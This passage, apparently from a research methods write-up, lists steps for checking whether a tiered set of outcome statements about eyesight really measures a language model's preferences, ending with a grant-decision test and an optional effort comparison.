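2. Check whether length or emotional tone rises with the tiers. If it does, rewrite some tiers so that the order by length no longer matches the order by quality. This needs no calls.
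3. Repeat all the comparisons in four wordings and both orders, with new letters each time (280 calls). The switch should stay within one tier of the prediction for most reference statements.
4. Plant a preference by instruction (140 calls). One character cares only about blind people, and another sees no value in eyesight beyond recognising faces. The first curve should rise earlier than the original, and the second should go flat after T4.
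5. Ask what a charity should pay at most for each of the 12 statements, ten times each (120 calls). Tiers that usually beat a reference statement should get higher prices than it does.
6. Give the model a decision to make without mentioning preferences (70 calls). For example, it could manage a foundation with money for one more grant, choose between an eye clinic and a library, and write the letter to the winner.
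7. If the model's weights are public, apply a probe trained on unrelated choices to the seven tiers.

The sixth step matters most because it is closest to how people use these models. It also changes the question, since a foundation may have reasons to prefer a library that serves a whole town. Small shifts in the switching point are therefore not a concern, but a curve that flattens or reverses is. If a ladder passes the earlier steps but fails this one, it still measures how the model answers questions about outcomes, and researchers should describe it that way.

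Researchers need to test effort only if they want to claim that the model is motivated by the outcome. They should then include an appeal for effort as a comparison, as Zhou and Ackerman did, because a null result means little unless something else can improve the model's work.
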